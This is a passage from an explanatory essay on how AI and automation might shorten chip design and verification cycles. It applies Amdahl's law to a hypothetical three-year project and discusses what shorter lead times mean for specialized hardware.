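Yazdanbakhsh would also like to shorten the hardware cycle to months. Automation has already done this for FPGAs. Yildirim and colleagues describe a tool that cuts design time from hundreds of engineering hours to less than ten minutes. But a custom chip still has to be manufactured after it is designed, while an FPGA already exists.

For custom chips, there are more plans than results. Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*, reports on a startup building an AI system to design and verify chips, but raising money is not evidence of a shorter schedule. Ding and Shang reused earlier proofs to check designs 2.5 times as fast in one controlled test, but only 1.25 times as fast when an agent was editing real programs. They have not yet run their whole method on a single design. Etched is developing three generations of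 hardware at once. If each takes three years, Etched could produce a new chip every year, but each chip would still depend on a guess about algorithms made three years earlier.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster design can shorten a chip project. Suppose a three-year project has a year of design, a year of verification, and a year of manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI made design ten times as fast, the project would still take about 25 months. Speeding up verification by the same factor would cut the total to just over 14 months. Taalas's two-month promise, if it holds, depends on using the same platform for every model, so that much of the design is already done.

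Shorter lead times would probably make hardware and algorithms more closely coupled. In the earlier example, cutting development from three years to one lowered the annual survival rate a workload needs to justify a specialized chip from 64% to 47%. More workloads would meet that threshold, so companies would have reason to build more specialized chips. Each new algorithm would then have to compete with an older one that already had hardware designed for it.
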